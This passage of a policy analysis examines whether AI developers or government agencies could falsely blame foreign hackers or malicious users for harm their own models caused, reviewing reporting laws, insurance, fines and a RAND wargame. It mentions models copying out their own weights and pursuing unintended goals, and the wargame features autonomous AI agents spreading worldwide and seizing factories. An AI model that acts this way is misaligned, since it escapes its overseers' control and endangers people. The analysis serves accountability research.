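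New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she wrote in her memorandum that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated outsider may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, interpret this to mean that developers can hedge about what they controlled and what others did. This is fair to a developer whose model somebody did alter, but it also gives a dishonest developer a lawful way to make a hedged false claim, which is the less risky kind of lie under the decision rule.

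The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adds deadlines, including five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying out its own weights. Signatories must also analyze the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, so a report that only alleged an attack would be incomplete. The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help run power grids, were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

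#### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

After the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on July 23, 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

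The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a report within 15 days when a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody is hurt. It does not list the theft of a model as an incident. If an intruder hijacked a model, the developer would probably still have to report it, because the developer did not intend what the model did. A stolen copy is harder to classify, since the thief might count as its operator and would have intended the harm. In that case, a developer could have a legal reason to say that a stolen copy was responsible.

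Blaming an outsider could also lead to a milder order. The department's response would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one user's account to shutting down the whole model. If a foreign hacker had used an ordinary account to trick the model into cutting the power, suspending that account might be enough, but it would not be if the model had acted by itself. The bill would therefore probably raise A by more than S.

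The maximum fine for defying an emergency order to shut down a model is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A developer that earns more than that from the model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. Few developers would refuse openly, because the government could also take them to court, but the comparison suggests how much honestly admitting a failure might cost a developer if it led to a shutdown.

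The bill exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as taking place in a controlled environment, but it does not define other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Under such a law, a developer might benefit more from calling an accident a test than from falsely blaming a saboteur.

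| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Stolen or altered model | Loss of control | Is testing exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after December 9 | Full liability if a defect contributed | Full liability if the model was defective | Covers only products on the market |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | Report; the code allows five days for stolen weights | Report; the code treats a model that copies itself out the same way | Mostly, before release |
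| California SB 53 | In force | Report within 15 days if it causes death or injury | The same | Only for deception in tests meant to provoke it |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Report within 72 hours if it causes death or injury | The same | The same as California |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Not listed separately | Report within 15 days, even without injuries | Yes |

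Other proposals could change these costs. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and to override state AI laws. A duty of care would raise A, and its effect on S would depend on whether it covered security as well as the model's behavior. As introduced, the rival FRONTIER Act in the House would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that give people stronger protection.

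Losing customers could hurt a developer more than any regulator could. A business can often switch to a competitor's model fairly quickly, and it would have good reason to do so if the developer's model itself seemed dangerous. It would probably worry less about an intruder whom the developer had since shut out.

### The cost of a believed attack

S depends on the kind of attack the developer alleges. It is probably highest for the theft of a model's weights, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce. The developer also can't shut down or repair a copy running on somebody else's computers. Customers and officials would ask what else the thief had taken, and the government might impose strict security rules on the whole company.

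A developer that wanted to lie about a failure would be wiser to blame a malicious user than foreign intruders. Claiming that a user tricked the model is much less damaging, because every developer's models are somewhat vulnerable to this and, like a DDoS attack, it does not require anyone to break into the company. Microsoft had real evidence when it blamed users for Tay's racist messages, but a company without evidence could make much the same claim.

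Government customers might react more strongly. American defense contractors that handle sensitive information must generally report a cyber incident within 72 hours, keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give investigators access on request. If a developer with such a contract invented an intruder, military investigators could ask for access to its systems to check the claim.

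However, a large supplier can survive doubts about its security. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, found in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It also criticized the company for taking six months to correct an inaccurate public statement about how the hackers had probably obtained the key. The government kept buying Microsoft's software, partly because replacing it would have been very hard. Agencies that come to depend on one developer's AI could face the same difficulty.

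#### What insurers will pay for

Insurance gives a developer a reason not to blame a foreign state for an attack. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or its ability to function. The policies must also explain how the insurer and the customer will decide whether a state was responsible. Few attacks on a single company would be that serious, but one that cut power to much of a country might be. A developer that publicly accused China would give its insurer an argument for refusing to pay.

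In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion for hostile or warlike action in Merck's insurance policies required some military action, so it did not apply to NotPetya, malicious code that had reached Merck through accounting software. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. The exclusions that Lloyd's requires mention cyberattacks explicitly, so a court could well read them differently.

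Exclusions for AI, by contrast, give developers a reason to blame outsiders. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. If a developer's liability policy excluded its model's mistakes, while its cyber policy covered crime but not major attacks by states, the developer would collect the most by blaming an ordinary criminal. Insurance therefore discourages accusations against foreign governments more than it discourages invented attacks.

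### Exposure and its penalties

A developer often doesn't hold all the records. Its model may run on a cloud company's machines, its customers may keep copies of what they sent and received, and a victim such as Hugging Face has its own logs. The electricity company in the example would know what commands the model had sent and when. Outsiders have fewer records when a model causes harm inside the developer's own network.

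AI also allows a test that is impossible after most accidents, such as a refinery explosion. Investigators can give the same model the same inputs and see what it does, as the UK AI Security Institute did after its incident in July 2026. If the model cuts the power in 30 of 100 reruns, and none of its inputs came from an attacker, its developer will struggle to blame an attacker. The test is only possible if someone saved the exact model and inputs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve a model's weights and operating data, but only after the department had issued an emergency order.

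A false story also becomes riskier as more people know the truth. If 50 employees know, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. With five employees, it is about 10 percent. Real employees influence each other and may own shares in the company, so these figures only illustrate why a liar would want to keep the group small.

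California bars AI developers from punishing employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The attorney general can therefore learn about problems that a company hides from the public. The protections do not cover disclosures to reporters. New York's final AI safety law has no whistleblower protections or required outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

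#### How much a lie could cost

California and New York forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property, so a false story about an accident that killed four people might fall outside the ban. The laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but managers who had convinced themselves on weak evidence that there was an intruder could still be liable.

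The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and they are small for companies of that size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose A is $500 million, S is $200 million and C is $300 million (invented figures). Lying pays if the chance of exposure is below 300/600, or 50 percent. Adding California's maximum fine to C lowers the threshold only to 300/601, or 49.9 percent.

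The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for giving the Commission misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. A fine of that size would raise C to 900 in the same example and lower the threshold to 25 percent. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how willingly it will use them.

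Managers also have personal reasons to be careful. Knowingly lying to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, and lying to investors can bring lawsuits and criminal charges. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach. He received probation. Sullivan concealed a real attack, but an executive who reported a fake one to investigators would take a similar risk.

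No American body investigates AI accidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The closest equivalent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed cyberattacks, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the department demand documents and testimony, but the audit it requires would check whether a developer had obeyed an order and would not have to establish what caused the incident.

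### Agencies that work in secret

Many of these pressures are weaker when a military or intelligence agency runs the model. Agencies have no customers to lose and usually no insurer, and when sued they can raise legal defenses that companies can't. California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity by the federal government. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

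An agency can keep its maintenance records secret for decades. In 1948 an American bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to produce its accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. The report became public about half a century later and showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. The families could not reopen the case, because the courts accepted that the report might once have revealed something secret. The Air Force had not blamed an enemy for the crash, but an agency that did could withhold the same kind of evidence.

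| Pressure to tell the truth | Private developer | Agency working in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts can usually order it to produce evidence | Immunity and secrecy can end a case early |
| Logs | Cloud companies, customers and victims may have copies | Mostly on classified networks, though contractors may keep some |
| Staff | Can talk to regulators with some protection, and to reporters at some risk | Can go to an inspector general or, by set procedures, to Congress; telling a reporter secrets may be a crime |
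| Investigators | Prosecutors, regulators and sometimes invited researchers | Inspectors general, and lawmakers or auditors with clearance |
| Lost business | Customers and investors can leave | None, though lawmakers can cut its budget |

Inspectors general are the main advantage agencies have over companies in exposing false accounts of failures. They work inside the agency but report to Congress as well as to its head, and they can read internal records without waiting for a lawsuit. The FCC's inspector general exposed the agency's false claim that it had suffered a cyberattack. But the secretary of defense and some other agency heads can block an investigation on national security grounds if they tell Congress, and a president can try to remove the inspectors. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate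 those who had sued.

Legislators may never hear of an operation that went wrong. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They found that at most one could lawfully be told, within 72 hours, that its government had authorized a cyber weapon that acts without human approval. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often also prevent them from learning about particular ongoing operations.

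Malik and colleagues write about decisions to use weapons, so their findings apply only partly to accidents, which a committee might examine after an operation. They suggest letting legislators question the technical staff in closed session, because consistent false testimony is harder to produce than a false written notice. They know of no direct test of this idea.

S also differs between agencies. An agency that guards a weapon may find it humiliating to say that an enemy took control of it, and may prefer to call the event an accident, as Russia did with the Moskva. An agency that fights foreign hackers might receive a larger budget after an attack, which would make S negative. In the first example in the decision rule's table, lowering S from 40 to −20 raises the threshold from 30 percent to 46 percent (120/260).

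The developer of a commercial model may criticize a government agency that uses it, because the developer won't want to take the blame for the agency's mistakes. When the UK AI Security Institute's test went wrong, both the institute and Anthropic published findings. A classified contract could prevent a developer from publishing its own.

### RAND's exercise on an attack of unknown origin

An exercise by the RAND Corporation, a research organization that often advises the American government, shows how much could depend on an early judgment about who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior national security officials advising the president.

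They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were now taking over factories.

What the participants wanted to do in the first part depended on whom they suspected:

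- **China:** They would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare forceful steps to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** They might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI:** They would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

The participants thought it would be very hard to confront China and work closely with it at the same time. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

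The exercise did not test blame avoidance, because none of the participants had a fault to hide. They weren't told whose AI it was, so their uncertainty was real. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The report also doesn't include the number of participants who favored each response. A later version could test for blame avoidance by privately telling one participant that his own department had released the agents and seeing whether he told the others.

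The results still matter for developers and agencies that might be tempted to lie. Participants noted that the government would need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks. An organization that had caused the disaster might therefore hold some of the evidence officials would need to choose between confronting China and asking for its help. The decision rule includes only the organization's own losses, but if a false accusation started a military crisis, nearly all of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

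### Why the temptation could be strong

The best argument that AI developers have an incentive to blame foreign attackers begins with how much they could lose by admitting fault. If a developer's AI caused deaths at a hospital, admitting it could lead to lawsuits, a shutdown order and the loss of the developer's most valuable product. Its executives might have only hours to speak before reporters and officials settled on an explanation, and a government already suspicious of China might be glad to hear that the developer suspected China too.

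A false claim of sabotage would also be plausible. Foreign governments do try to break into technology companies, and a hijacked model can do the same harm as one that misbehaves by itself. The developer may be the only organization with the complete records, and it can cite national security to justify withholding them. It doesn't need to make a firm accusation, because a statement that it "cannot rule out a state actor" would be very difficult to disprove. Fines under state law are also too small to matter much. As models do more work inside companies and agencies, fewer accidents may leave evidence with an outside victim.

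The people deciding whether to blame a saboteur may also have a stronger incentive to do so than the company as a whole. A chief executive who expects to lose his job if the model is found to be at fault gains time from any investigation of an intruder, even if the company ends up worse off.

### Why it could be weak

The opposing argument is that a developer has better ways to avoid blame than inventing a saboteur, whom the FBI would try to find. It can keep quiet if nobody has noticed the incident, call the incident a test, blame a careless customer, or describe its model as alarmingly powerful.

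Alleging an attack also doesn't free a developer from much of its responsibility. The developer would still have to file the same incident reports in California and New York, and in Europe it could owe victims the same damages. American lawyers doubt that the attacker's identity would help a developer much if its defenses were poor. A developer that claimed a foreign state had taken over its model would be admitting that it could not secure a technology it had described as dangerous, and officials might shut the model down for that reason alone.

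This argument is convincing when a developer firmly claims that a foreign break-in caused an accident that harmed another company, because the victim's records and a rerun of the model could both contradict the claim. It is less convincing when the developer vaguely blames a malicious user, since that carries little risk and may be impossible to disprove. It is weakest for a secret agency, which may hold the only logs and have the power to classify them.
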